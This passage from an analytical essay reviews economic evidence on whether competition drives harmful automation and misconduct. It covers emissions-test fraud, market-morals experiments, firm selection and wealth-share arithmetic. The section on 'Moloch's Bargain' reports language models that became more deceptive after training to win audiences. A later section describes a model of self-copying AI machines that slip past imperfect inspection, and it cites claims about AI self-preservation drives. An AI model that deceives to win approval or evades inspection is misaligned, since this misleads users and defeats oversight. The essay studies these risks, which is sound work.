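The assumption of fixed output raises a more serious problem. In the basic version, the firms produce as much after automating as before, and the price falls until all of it sells. When the industry loses 0.35 in revenue, its customers pay 0.35 less for the same quantity of goods. Motorists gain in the same way when two petrol stations stop fixing their prices.

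Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't count this gain. They add up workers' income and firms' profits in money, and call the result of over-automation a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that is no one else's gain. When they discuss more productive AI, they acknowledge that their measure understates the real gains to consumption, and say they are not claiming that such AI reduces welfare overall.

Firms and buyers together gain the full saving of 0.7 per task, so at k = 1 their combined gain is greatest when firms automate 70 per cent of tasks, slightly more than the 65 per cent that competing firms choose. But each displaced worker loses 0.7, which cancels the saving, and integration costs add to the loss. Automation in the example is therefore still harmful overall, but the reason is that displaced workers stay poor. If they recovered 60 per cent of their wages through useful new work, automating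 up to 30 per cent of tasks would benefit society as a whole.

An appendix to the paper discusses a related objection. When income moves from workers to owners, who save more of it, interest rates should fall until other people borrow and spend the extra savings, so demand moves elsewhere in the economy instead of disappearing. The paper accepts that this would happen in an economy without frictions, and that it would remove the case for the proposed tax. It argues that the loss is real if interest rates are already close to zero, or if displaced workers can't borrow against their future earnings. The case for the tax therefore depends on conditions that are missing from the paper's model, which covers a single period and has no interest rate.

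They also suggest looking for the effect in profits. A technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits, so falling profits during mass layoffs would be hard to explain without something like their mechanism. They say layoffs have not yet reached the scale this test requires. NDTV reports that Tsoukalas has warned against treating the paper as a prophecy of economic collapse or an argument against AI.

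### Harmful automation without a race

Other economists explain excessive automation without relying on rivalry between firms. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that displace workers but do little to raise productivity or improve service. If a self-checkout machine costs 0.9 and replaces a cashier who costs 1, the shop saves only 0.1, while the cashier loses 0.7 if she recovers 30 per cent of her wage.

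In *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*, Brown reports four reasons Acemoglu gives for why firms buy such machines. Some machines shift work to customers, who scan their own groceries or press numbers on the phone until they reach a person. Some bring only a tiny gain, but firms buy them anyway because they don't bear the social cost of displacing their workers. Some managers believe the hype. Others accept poor results now to collect data and be ahead in ten years.

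Only the last of these reasons clearly involves a race. Acemoglu's example of firms that shift work to customers is US airlines, which can keep unpopular telephone systems because they face little competition. More competition might restrain them. Hype can also lead firms to adopt technology that doesn't lower their costs. Tesla tried to fully automate its California assembly plant but suffered delays and malfunctions, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, later called the attempt a mistake. The spread of a technology therefore doesn't prove that it was efficient, even for the firms that bought it.

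In *Inefficient Automation* (2025), Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi focus on displaced workers who can't borrow. Suppose a typist loses her job to automation and will earn her old wage again after two years of training. A loan would let her spread the loss over many years. If no bank will lend to her, she has to cut her spending sharply during the training, and her former employer has no reason to consider that hardship when deciding whether to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that this problem would arise even with a single firm, whereas the one they describe requires competition. A government that followed Beraja and Zorzi's reasoning would slow automation to protect workers rather than profits.

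AI can also make both a firm and its workers worse off. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes acceptable work much easier but helps less with careful work. Suppose good output is worth 10 to a firm. Careful work always produces good output, and the worker would need 3 to make up for the effort. Minimal work produces it 60 per cent of the time, and she would need only 1.2. The firm can't observe effort, so it pays only for good output, and it has to pay at least 4.5 to give her a reason to work carefully. At that pay, the firm earns 5.5 and the worker is 1.5 better off than without the job.

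If AI reduces the cost of minimal work to 0.8 and leaves the cost of careful work at 3, the firm has to pay 5.5 for careful work and would keep only 4.5. It does better to pay 0.8 for minimal work and keep 5.2 on average. That is 0.3 less than it kept without AI, and the worker loses her whole gain of 1.5. Workers may still adopt AI on their own, as Fahn and colleagues find they do even in some cases where both sides end up worse off.

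The pressure can also come from the machine's seller. *Replaceable but Employed* (Joshua Gans, 2026) describes a developer who demonstrates a machine in public before licensing it. The demonstration makes the same work feel less meaningful when people do it. This can create demand for the machine and make it profitable to develop even when society loses.

### When rivals' adoption weakens the incentive

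In all these models, firms automate too much. Gans (2022), in *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market*, shows that competition can also lead firms to adopt too little AI, depending on what the AI does. He considers firms that use it to predict demand for a product they can't store, such as fresh bread. A bakery would otherwise hire the same number of people every day, but a prediction lets it produce more on days when the price will be high and less when it will be low.

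In his main example, demand is either high or low. If the two are equally likely, a prediction is worth 0.0625 to the first firm that buys it, on top of a normal profit of 0.25. But each firm that adopts makes total supply follow demand more closely, so prices vary less. Once nearly every other firm has adopted, a prediction is worth only about 0.028. If adopting costs 0.04, half of the firms adopt. The others still earn 0.25, so their rivals' adoption doesn't ruin them or give them a reason to adopt too.

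This example assumes that labour, which firms can adjust quickly, has the same weight in production as buildings and equipment, which they can't. If labour has less weight, adopters produce less on average, the average price rises in the short run, and firms without AI earn more than before. Fewer firms then adopt than would maximise their joint profit. If labour has more weight, adopters produce more on average, and firms without AI earn less. Firms may also learn about demand without paying for a prediction, because wages rise when rivals with good forecasts start hiring.

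Gans accepts the usual rule for technologies that simply lower production costs. As more firms adopt them, prices fall, and firms that hold back lose profit. He makes an exception for AI that helps firms match output to demand. Software that takes over a call centre's work fits the usual rule better, while software that calculates how many people the call centre should employ on Monday may fit the exception.

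## Does competition make people and AI systems act more harmfully?

Firms can gain at other people's expense by automating jobs or by cheating. Economists have tested whether firms and people cheat more when they compete, and computer scientists have begun to run similar tests on language models, the AI systems that write text.

In 2004, the economist Andrei Shleifer explained why competition might lead to more cheating. A firm that employs children or bribes customs officers can undercut an honest rival, which then has to copy it or lose business. Shleifer also expected an opposite effect in the long run, because competition makes countries richer and richer people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct.

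This argument doesn't show whether firms are more tempted to cheat when ten compete than when two do. Suppose cheating would bring a firm 10 extra customers and it earns 50 on each, a gain of 500. With more rivals, customers switch more readily, so cheating might bring in 20. But the rivals also push prices down, and if the firm then earns only 25 per customer, it still gains 500. If the government fixes the price, the firm still earns 50 per customer and gains 1,000. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in *The Morality of Markets*, likewise argue that even intense competition need not stop suppliers who care about the consequences of their actions from behaving ethically.

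The kind of misconduct may matter too. Thanassoulis (2022) models practices such as mis-selling and money laundering, and concludes that a market with many small firms is not vulnerable to them if firms respond to new rivals by moving into niches, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response.

### Garages that test their customers' cars

New York State fixes the fee that private garages charge to test whether cars pollute too much, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Drivers want to pass, and a garage that passes them is more likely to keep their repair business. Passing a car that pollutes too much harms the people who breathe its exhaust.

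Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 stations. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates for cars of the same model, age and mileage in the same area. Each additional rival raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points on average. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, that is roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and further rivals continued to raise the pass rate up to the fifth or sixth.

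Stations with many neighbours may differ from isolated ones in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs that competition was the cause. They examined 442 stations that test only the vehicles of their own city government, university or utility company. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Bennett and colleagues also compared older and newer cars, because a loophole in the rules made cheating easier on the older ones. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes just before the test, but this leaves some of the car's electronic self-checks unfinished. The rules allowed two unfinished checks on cars from before model year 2001 and only one on newer cars. Each rival raised the pass rate of older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer cars, which is hard to explain without cheating.

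Pass rates rose most at new stations, by about 0.29 points per rival, against 0.07 at established stations. New stations were also in more danger, since 40 per cent of them stopped testing within a year. An established station risked less by honestly failing a customer's car, because that customer became only 11 per cent less likely to return the following year.

The effect is well established but small. An average station had 1.6 rivals within two blocks, which would raise its pass rate by about 0.14 percentage points. Earlier studies of California, Mexico and New York estimated that 20 to 50 per cent of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. Even at 20 per cent, fraud would account for about 1.75 points of the pass rate, twelve times the effect of nearby rivals. The comparison is rough, because those studies covered an older test that was easier to manipulate, and a station without close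 neighbours still competes with garages further away. But it suggests that many garages cheat even without a rival nearby. Enforcement was loose enough to allow this. In 2010 the state audited every station at least once and revoked or suspended the licences of 175.

Competition can also improve what customers get. Olivares and Cachon (2009) found that car dealers with more competitors kept more cars in stock, although the increase shrank with each added competitor, up to the eighth. Other studies found that factories and retailers kept less stock when they faced more competition. Car dealers and test stations both gave customers more of what they wanted, but only the stations' false passes harmed other people, such as those who live near roads. More competition therefore seems most dangerous where customers benefit from the misconduct, because they then reward firms for it.

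Even widespread cheating can have little effect on the outcome. Snyder found that competing liver-transplant centres exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list. Because all the centres did this, patients ended up in much the same order as if every centre had been honest.

### Mice, donations and bargaining

The garages had a financial reason to cheat, so it is hard to tell from their conduct whether competition also weakens people's scruples. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this with live mice. Some participants chose on their own between receiving €10 and saving a mouse that would otherwise be gassed. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, knowing that a mouse would die if they agreed. Forty-six per cent of those deciding alone accepted the €10, while 72 per cent of the sellers accepted €10 or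 less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

But the people deciding alone made one choice, while the sellers bargained ten times. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) tested the effects of bargaining and repetition separately. In their experiment in Zurich, 404 participants could take a share of 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters give 60 francs to a charity that pays for operations on leprosy patients in India. Some bargained in pairs and others decided alone, and each group included people who did so once and people who did so ten times. The table shows the percentage who accepted 10 francs or less. For participants who had ten rounds, it gives separate figures based on the lowest and the median amount each accepted.

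| | One round | Ten rounds, lowest amount | Ten rounds, median amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Bargaining | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Bargaining made no significant difference in any column, while repetition made a large one. Part of the effect of repetition comes from counting each person's lowest amount from ten rounds, as Falk and Szech also did, which gives a person ten chances to give in. About 60 per cent of Bartling's participants who decided alone ten times changed their minds at least once. Going by their lowest amounts, 89 per cent of these people would take 10 francs or less, but going by their highest amounts, only 42 per cent would. Repetition still affected the median, where the method of counting matters less. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another.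 They claim only that neither experiment demonstrates that markets erode morals, not that markets never do.

### Why the experiments disagree

In both experiments, a participant who refused to deal was certain to save the mouse or the donation, but in most markets someone else will make the sale. *Morals in multi-unit markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2020) tested whether this matters, using groups of five buyers and five sellers. Each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. Other participants decided alone for the same number of rounds, so repetition could not explain any difference between them and the traders.

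When each trader could trade only one unit, participants cared somewhat less about the donations than those who decided alone. When any trader could supply or buy everything, participants traded as much as completely selfish people would. In that market, 83 per cent tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and cancelled a donation, compared with 16 per cent in the one-unit market. Ziegler and colleagues attribute most of the change to what they call the replacement logic, the thought that refusing to trade is pointless because another trader will step in. Participants who thought others would replace them traded more. The researchers also considered whether a few unscrupulous people were doing most of the trading, but the outcome was just as bad in a market of people with similar, moderate scruples.

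Participants rated the trades as about equally inappropriate in all the markets, so they were acting against a norm they still recognised. After trading in the markets with many trades per person, they were also too pessimistic about one another's morals. Someone who judges people's values by their behaviour in a competitive market could make the same mistake.

The replacement logic, that someone else will act if you don't, resembles the premise that those who hold back must follow or fail, but it can apply even when holding back doesn't threaten survival. A trader who refuses loses only the small profit on the sale. Similarly, a manager could justify automating a department by telling herself that the work will go to a cheaper competitor anyway, even if her firm could survive without the contract.

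It is unclear why Ziegler found some erosion in the one-unit market and Bartling found none in a similar one. One possible reason is that the people deciding alone faced different choices in the two studies. In Bartling's version, they split the money with a passive partner, so taking it could benefit someone else, as a market deal does. In Ziegler's version, as in Falk and Szech's, only the person deciding received money. If people find it easier to cancel a donation when a partner benefits too, that excuse would count as an effect of the market in Ziegler's comparison but not in Bartling's.

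In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) measured how much such choices matter. They asked research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of the designs at the same time with 18,123 participants. In one, people earned 10 pence for each puzzle they reported solving, and in the competitive version they earned another 70 pence if they reported more than a rival. In another, people competed for a £10 bonus and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

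On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the competitive version would behave worse than one from the other version about 52 times in 100. Results varied widely between designs, with four showing a clear negative effect and one a clear positive effect. If effects across designs also follow a bell curve, the spread that Huber's team estimated implies that competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A single experiment like Falk and Szech's is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

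The reasons for this variation are mostly unknown. Huber and colleagues sorted the designs by the kind of moral behaviour, by whether winning paid money, and by whether bad behaviour helped people win. Together these features explained at most 6.4 per cent of the variation, although 45 designs are too few to detect moderate differences. The average also combines results from designs that tested two questions. In 26 designs, bad behaviour could help a participant win, as the efficiency assumption requires. The other 19 tested whether competing makes people less kind when unkindness doesn't help them win. All the participants were strangers online playing for small sums, with no job or business at risk.

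### Language models trained to win an audience

A language model has no livelihood to protect, but a developer can train it on the messages that win a competition. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), whose title refers to Alexander's essay, tested this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by another language model, chose between two messages at a time. One training method taught each model to write more like the winning messages. A second method, text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's reasons for its choices.

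The table gives results for text feedback. The third column shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. The last two columns show the percentage of messages that a separate AI judge flagged as misrepresenting the product or spreading disinformation.

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
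|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. Populist rhetoric in the election statements also increased, from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama.

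El and Zou mostly report relative increases, which sound more dramatic. The 188.6 per cent increase in social media disinformation is the rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent in the table, or from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. Their abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in misrepresentation, but these come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. For Llama's sales pitches, either increase is smaller than the variation between the judge's repeated readings of the untrained model's pitches.

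Success and deception were also less closely linked than the title suggests. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The gains were as large as with the first audience, or larger. On average, populism and misrepresentation rose again, by 19 and 18 per cent, but election disinformation did not change. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Qwen's sales pitches won 57.8 per cent of the time with this audience, and misrepresentation rose by about 6 per cent. With the first audience, they won barely more than half the time, but misrepresentation rose by 40 per cent.

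The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of competition either. El and Zou compared models before and after training, but every contest had two messages, so they did not vary the number of competitors. They tested whether rewarding a model for winning approval makes it less honest. A monopolist that trained a model to persuade customers might get the same result, and the effect would matter to any seller whose customers can't check its claims.

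A simulated audience can show which messages appeal at first reading. El and Zou checked this by asking people to choose between descriptions by the trained and untrained versions of Llama. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), almost exactly the simulated result. The test covered one model and one task, and nobody bought anything. Real customers can discover that the case isn't silicone, return it and leave a bad review, and the seller may face a regulator. The simulation leaves out these consequences, so the adopter never suffers from the harm it causes. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise invented claims, which would reduce the problem.

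The researchers also ran into a restriction themselves when OpenAI's system rejected their attempt to train one of its models on election material through the company's service. They met no comparable block on training for sales or social media.

Simulated customers may become more realistic if people let AI assistants do their shopping, because sellers would then be writing for language models. But a shopping assistant could compare a pitch with the manufacturer's description, which the simulated customers didn't have.

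## How hard does the market punish firms that hold back?

Four in ten of New York's new test stations stopped testing within a year, so their owners had good reason to fear losing customers. The third premise of the efficiency assumption, that those who hold back must follow or fail, depends on most firms being in a similar position. The main argument for this premise is that only profitable firms survive in a market, whatever their managers intend.

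### Selection without intention

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, and an economist who knows which one can predict where travellers will still be driving. In the same way, profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whether or not anyone in them understands why.

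Alchian applies this to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman surveyed says he has not changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already use less labour per machine now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the industry ends up using less labour. By this reasoning, an industry could automate even if no manager in it decided to.

Alchian claims only that survivors make a profit, which means doing better than their actual rivals. As in a race, the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". A firm can therefore hold back safely as long as its rivals do. In 1953, Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that economists can treat firms as if they maximised their returns, because firms that behave differently tend to lose resources. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the debate that followed and conclude that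 Friedman's claim holds only in some economies.

### Why selection can be slow or incomplete

In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls that his 1964 dissertation tested Friedman's claim with simple models of an industry. The result depended on several assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned. Winter and Richard Nelson later described a case in which the claim holds. If prices are fixed, all firms have access to the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their profits, the most profitable firms grow fastest and eventually dominate.

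Even in that case, "eventually" can be a long time. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other grows by 6 per cent and makes a profit every year. The slower firm still has 41 per cent of their combined business after ten years, and 14 per cent after fifty.

When prices can change, the outcome is less certain. As firms with one method grow, they affect the prices of what they buy and sell, which may make a different method more profitable. For example, a demand forecast is worth less to each of Gans's bakeries once the others have one too. Blume and Easley found that the mix of firms may then never stabilize, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

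Chance also affects which firms survive. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve, so a run of losses eventually bankrupts it. The policy that earns owners the most on average therefore does not give a firm its best chance of surviving.

Alchian also expected firms to copy whatever successful firms have in common. Winter objects that rivals can't easily learn a practice that a successful firm never consciously chose. He also points out that large firms run day to day on standard procedures and seldom calculate which option is best.

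### How long do inefficient firms last?

Productivity varies widely between firms that make similar things. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), the economist Chad Syverson reports that within narrowly defined US manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes, on average, almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as a plant at the 10th. Plants also keep roughly 60 to 80 per cent of their advantage or disadvantage from one year to the next. At that rate, between 8 and 33 per cent of a gap remains after five years, so low productivity is common but a particular plant's position can change.

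The gaps are larger in China and India. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2009) estimates that manufacturing productivity would rise by 30 to 50 per cent in China and 40 to 60 per cent in India if labour and capital moved to more productive plants until both countries used them as well as the United States does. Errors in the data may account for some of these estimated gains, but the results suggest that in both countries many less productive plants kept workers and capital that better ones could have used.

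These measures can also make high prices look like efficiency. If two plants make the same amount of concrete from the same inputs, the one that charges more looks more productive when researchers measure output in money. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson avoided this problem in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008) by studying products with separate data on prices and quantities. Low costs helped plants survive, but so did strong demand. Markets therefore select for profit, and a firm with high costs can survive if customers want its product enough. A firm can also survive by shifting its costs onto other people, as the dye works does when it releases untreated water.

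Some inefficiency lasts because buyers can't recognise it. In *Why is it so hard to buy things that work well?*, Luu disputes the common view that a badly run company would already have lost to a better one. He describes a leading product that lost, duplicated and corrupted data when copying it between databases. The product could not work reliably because it needed to reread a log that one of the databases deletes after use, yet experts widely recommended it. Luu's evidence is mostly anecdotal, but his examples show how a company can succeed by advertising reliability it doesn't have.

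He also quotes Alan Greenspan, who ran an economics consultancy before he became chairman of the US central bank. Greenspan hired women because other employers undervalued them, which gave him better work for the same money. Yet discrimination lasted for decades. Greenspan's firm had about 25 employees, too few to raise the wages of women economists or threaten the employers who refused to hire them. A better method puts pressure on rivals only if the firms that use it can grow.

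### What happens when competition gets stronger

Stronger competition raises productivity, sometimes quickly. In *Competition and Productivity* (2010), Holmes and Schmitz review several cases, including the iron ore mines around the Great Lakes. For decades, these mines had faced little foreign competition in supplying the region's steelmakers. In the early 1980s, demand for steel collapsed and Brazilian ore became a serious alternative. Output per worker, which had barely changed in the preceding decade, roughly doubled within a few years. Much of the improvement came from changes to work practices, such as relaxing the rules on who could do which job.

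The mines could have changed those rules earlier, but they didn't until their survival was at stake. A long period of slow change therefore doesn't guarantee that change will be slow in the next few years.

Competition could raise average productivity by closing unproductive plants or by making the surviving plants better. Backus (2020), in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, tested both explanations with data on American plants that make ready-mixed concrete. Concrete has to reach the building site before it sets, so plants compete mainly with others nearby. He found that plants in more competitive areas were more productive, but found no evidence that this was because unproductive plants closed or lost sales to better rivals. Competition seemed to make individual plants more productive.

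This evidence better supports the claim that firms follow their rivals than the claim that they fail. Firms under pressure often improve before they go out of business, so competition changes firms faster than bankruptcy counts suggest. Managers can also choose how to respond, and may specialise or manage better instead of adopting their rivals' method.

### Room to hold back

Suppose a product sells for 100 and costs every firm 90 to make. One firm then finds a method that lowers its cost to 80. If it keeps its price at 100, it earns more and its rivals lose nothing. If it cuts its price to 95, a rival that matches it still earns 5 per unit. Rivals make losses only when they have to sell for less than 90. A firm with market power may prefer to keep its price high for the larger margin. But once several firms have the new method, competition among them pushes the price towards 80.

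If the price elsewhere falls to 85, a firm that keeps the old method can still stay open as long as enough loyal customers will pay 5 more for its product. But they have to know what they are paying for. Luu gives the example of Volvo, which tried to make its cars safer than standard crash tests could show. Too few buyers valued the difference, and the company lost its independence and moved into a small luxury market. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions might have the same problem, because customers can't easily see whether the decisions are better.

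Patient owners can also protect a firm. If 6 of the firm's 90 in costs is the return its investors expect, an owner who forgoes that return can sell at 84. This is easier when the owner's own money is invested. In the extreme case Blume and Easley consider, with a complete range of financial markets and investors who all have correct expectations, nobody funds a firm that fails to maximise profit, so it never opens. If some investors do fund such a firm, how long it survives depends on how long their money lasts.

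An owner's wealth grows at a rate equal to the return she earns multiplied by the share of that return she saves. If she earns 10 per cent and saves half of it, her wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. If she holds back and earns only 6 per cent, but saves nine tenths of it, her wealth grows by 5.4 per cent a year. She can therefore hold back indefinitely without falling behind, as long as rivals who earn 10 per cent save no more than 54 per cent of their return. If they also save nine tenths, their wealth grows by 9 per cent a year and she falls behind.

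### Does a small sacrifice add up?

The last possibility worries people who expect automated companies to reinvest everything. Blume and Easley describe a model in which an investor who saves at the highest rate and judges the odds correctly ends up with all the wealth. But that result concerns the long run, and Paul Christiano argued that the process would be extremely slow. In his example, if others saved 99 per cent of their income, you saved 95 per cent, and the economy grew 10,000-fold, your share of the world would fall by about half.

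The fall is smaller if wealth grows in proportion to saving. If everyone earns the same return r, the others' wealth grows at 0.99r and yours at 0.95r. By the time theirs has grown 10,000-fold, yours has grown by a factor of

10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900.

Your share is then 6,900/10,000, or about 69 per cent, of its starting value. The table repeats the calculation for lower savings rates, assuming that others always save 99 per cent and that your wealth is too small to affect the total.

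| Share of income you save | Growth in your wealth | Your final share of the economy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 91.5% | 5,000-fold | 50% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |
| 25% | 10-fold | 0.1% |

Your share would halve if you saved only about 91.5 per cent of your income, or if the economy grew about 28-million-fold. Christiano's figure could also be right if the percentages referred to wealth instead of income. If you kept 95 per cent of your fortune in each period and others kept 99 per cent of theirs, your share would halve in about 17 periods, and the economy would have to grow by roughly 70 per cent in each period to reach 10,000 times its size. At an ordinary growth rate of 3 per cent a year, you would spend 5 per cent of your fortune annually and earn only about 4 per cent on it, so you would slowly run out of money.

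Christiano's conclusion still holds after the correction, since you lose 31 per cent of your share instead of the half he claimed. But this is true only if holding back slows your growth just a little. He notes that people worldwide currently save only about 25 per cent of their income. If they kept saving at that rate while automated companies saved nearly everything, they would become ten times richer, but their share of the economy would fall to a thousandth. In the earlier two-firm example, a firm that refuses to adopt earns 6 while its rival, which adopts, earns 12. If both reinvested all their earnings and earned in proportion to their size, the refusing firm would grow half as fast, much like the saver in the third row.

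Taxes could slow this further. Christiano noted that taxes usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers than these differences in saving. He also expected losses through war to matter more than the differences.

Critch replied that small early advantages would accumulate because others would copy them. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group within A begins to put efficiency first. The change is too subtle to alarm the leaders of either culture. A becomes more productive and starts to threaten B, whose leaders respond by allowing a similar group to develop. The easiest way for people in B to gain influence may also be to invest in the ruthless group or imitate it.

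Copying could matter much more than the difference in savings. If 2 per cent of the remaining careful owners began copying the ruthless ones each year, only 36 per cent would still be careful after fifty years, however much they saved. Critch did not estimate this rate. Christiano agreed that the ruthless group would have an advantage once imitating it became the best way to gain influence, but he asked why it would do better in the first place, since people who care about human welfare can also invest for the future.

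### Machines that favour their own reproduction

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes one way a harmful type could gain such an advantage. In its economic model, a machine that spends too much of its output on copying itself spreads because buyers can't reliably tell it from a useful one.

Each firm runs one machine, made up of hardware and the AI that controls it. People decide how much electricity the machine gets, and the AI divides the machine's output between goods for people and new machines that run the same code. Suppose a machine produces 3 units per period. An efficient machine makes 1 replacement and 2 units of goods, which are just enough to pay for its electricity. Then a copying error creates a few machines that each make 1.1 new machines and only 1.9 units of goods.

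If buyers know exactly which code each machine runs, the market can stop the error from spreading. Buyers pay nothing for the faulty type, so a firm that runs one earns only the 1.9 from its goods. It can't cover its electricity bill of 2 and switches the machine off. Ely and Szentes prove only that such prices can exist. If every machine sold for 1, the firm would earn 1.9 from goods and 1.1 from new machines, as much as with an efficient machine. It would have no reason to switch the faulty machine off, and the error would spread.

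If buyers can't tell the machines apart at all, both types get the same price and the same amount of electricity. The number of faulty machines grows by 10% each period, so if nothing else changes, there are about 117 times as many after fifty periods. In the only stable outcome, machines produce only more machines, and people have nothing to consume.

The main result is that almost perfect inspection leads to the same outcome. Suppose buyers see how many new machines each firm made, with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, and errors become steadily rarer towards those limits. An efficient machine can produce any reading up to 1.1, so only a higher reading proves that a machine is faulty. Half the time, buyers catch a type that makes 1.1 copies. If they then destroy everything it made, it multiplies by only 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 in each period and dies out. But a type that makes 1.01 copies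 escapes 99.5 per cent of the time, so it multiplies by 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, and slowly spreads. Better inspection catches smaller faults, but there is always some fault small enough to spread.

The proof relies on errors near the limits being extremely rare. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the second type 5 per cent of the time. That type would then multiply by only about 0.96, and the proof would no longer work.

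Ely and Szentes also don't calculate how long the collapse would take. In the example with steadily rarer errors, even the fastest-spreading fault takes about 140 periods to double in number if buyers destroy all the machines they catch. If the errors were ten times smaller, it would take about 14,000. People would have a long time to notice that they were getting fewer goods, but in the model nobody can correct the code. The supply of electricity is also fixed, so its owners keep providing it even when they no longer receive any goods. Real owners would probably cut the power well before then.

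Firms in this model don't choose the faulty machines to keep up with rivals, so the model gives little support to the premise that firms must copy them or fail. The danger it describes is that a harmful type of machine spreads even though no firm gains by adopting it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) examines a related form of evolution, in which AI systems design their own successors. Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will give AI systems drives for dominance and self-preservation, but *The Selfish Machine* calls his argument "not compelling as it stands". Ely and Szentes don't assume such drives, and their machines never compete directly with people.

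## Did friction stop earlier labour-saving technologies or only delay them?

Less efficient firms can survive for years, so a cheaper method may spread slowly even where firms compete. Electric motors took about 36 years to supply half of the power that drove American factory machinery. The telephone company AT&T finished replacing manual switchboards 89 years after an inventor showed how to do without them. Both technologies eventually replaced the older ones, but laws kept a few other technologies out of a market for generations.

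### Factories built around a shaft

In the 1880s, a typical factory had one steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling. Belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows along the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop a whole room.

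Early buyers of large electric motors used them to replace steam engines but kept the shafts and belts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) shows why they gained little. In 1891, electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power but more expensive for large plants. Some firms then divided the shafts into short sections and gave each its own motor, which typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal. But fuel made up at most about 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so this reduced total cost by less than 1 per cent and put little competitive pressure on rivals that kept their steam engines.

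The large gain came from rearranging the factory. Once each machine had its own electric motor, it could be placed wherever the sequence of work required, and cranes could pass overhead. Manufacturers reported 20 to 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. They often reported these gains at engineering meetings, where firms with disappointing results had less reason to speak, so the average gain may have been smaller.

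David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay in electrifying factories before the 1920s to old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam factory costs 100 a year to run and an electric one 85, and the cost of building either, spread over its life, is 20 a year. The owner of a steam factory has already paid for the building, so she compares 100 with 105 for a new electric factory, and she waits. A newcomer, who has to build anyway, compares 120 with 105 and chooses electricity. The premise that a change lowers the adopter's full cost can therefore hold for new factories long before it holds for old ones.

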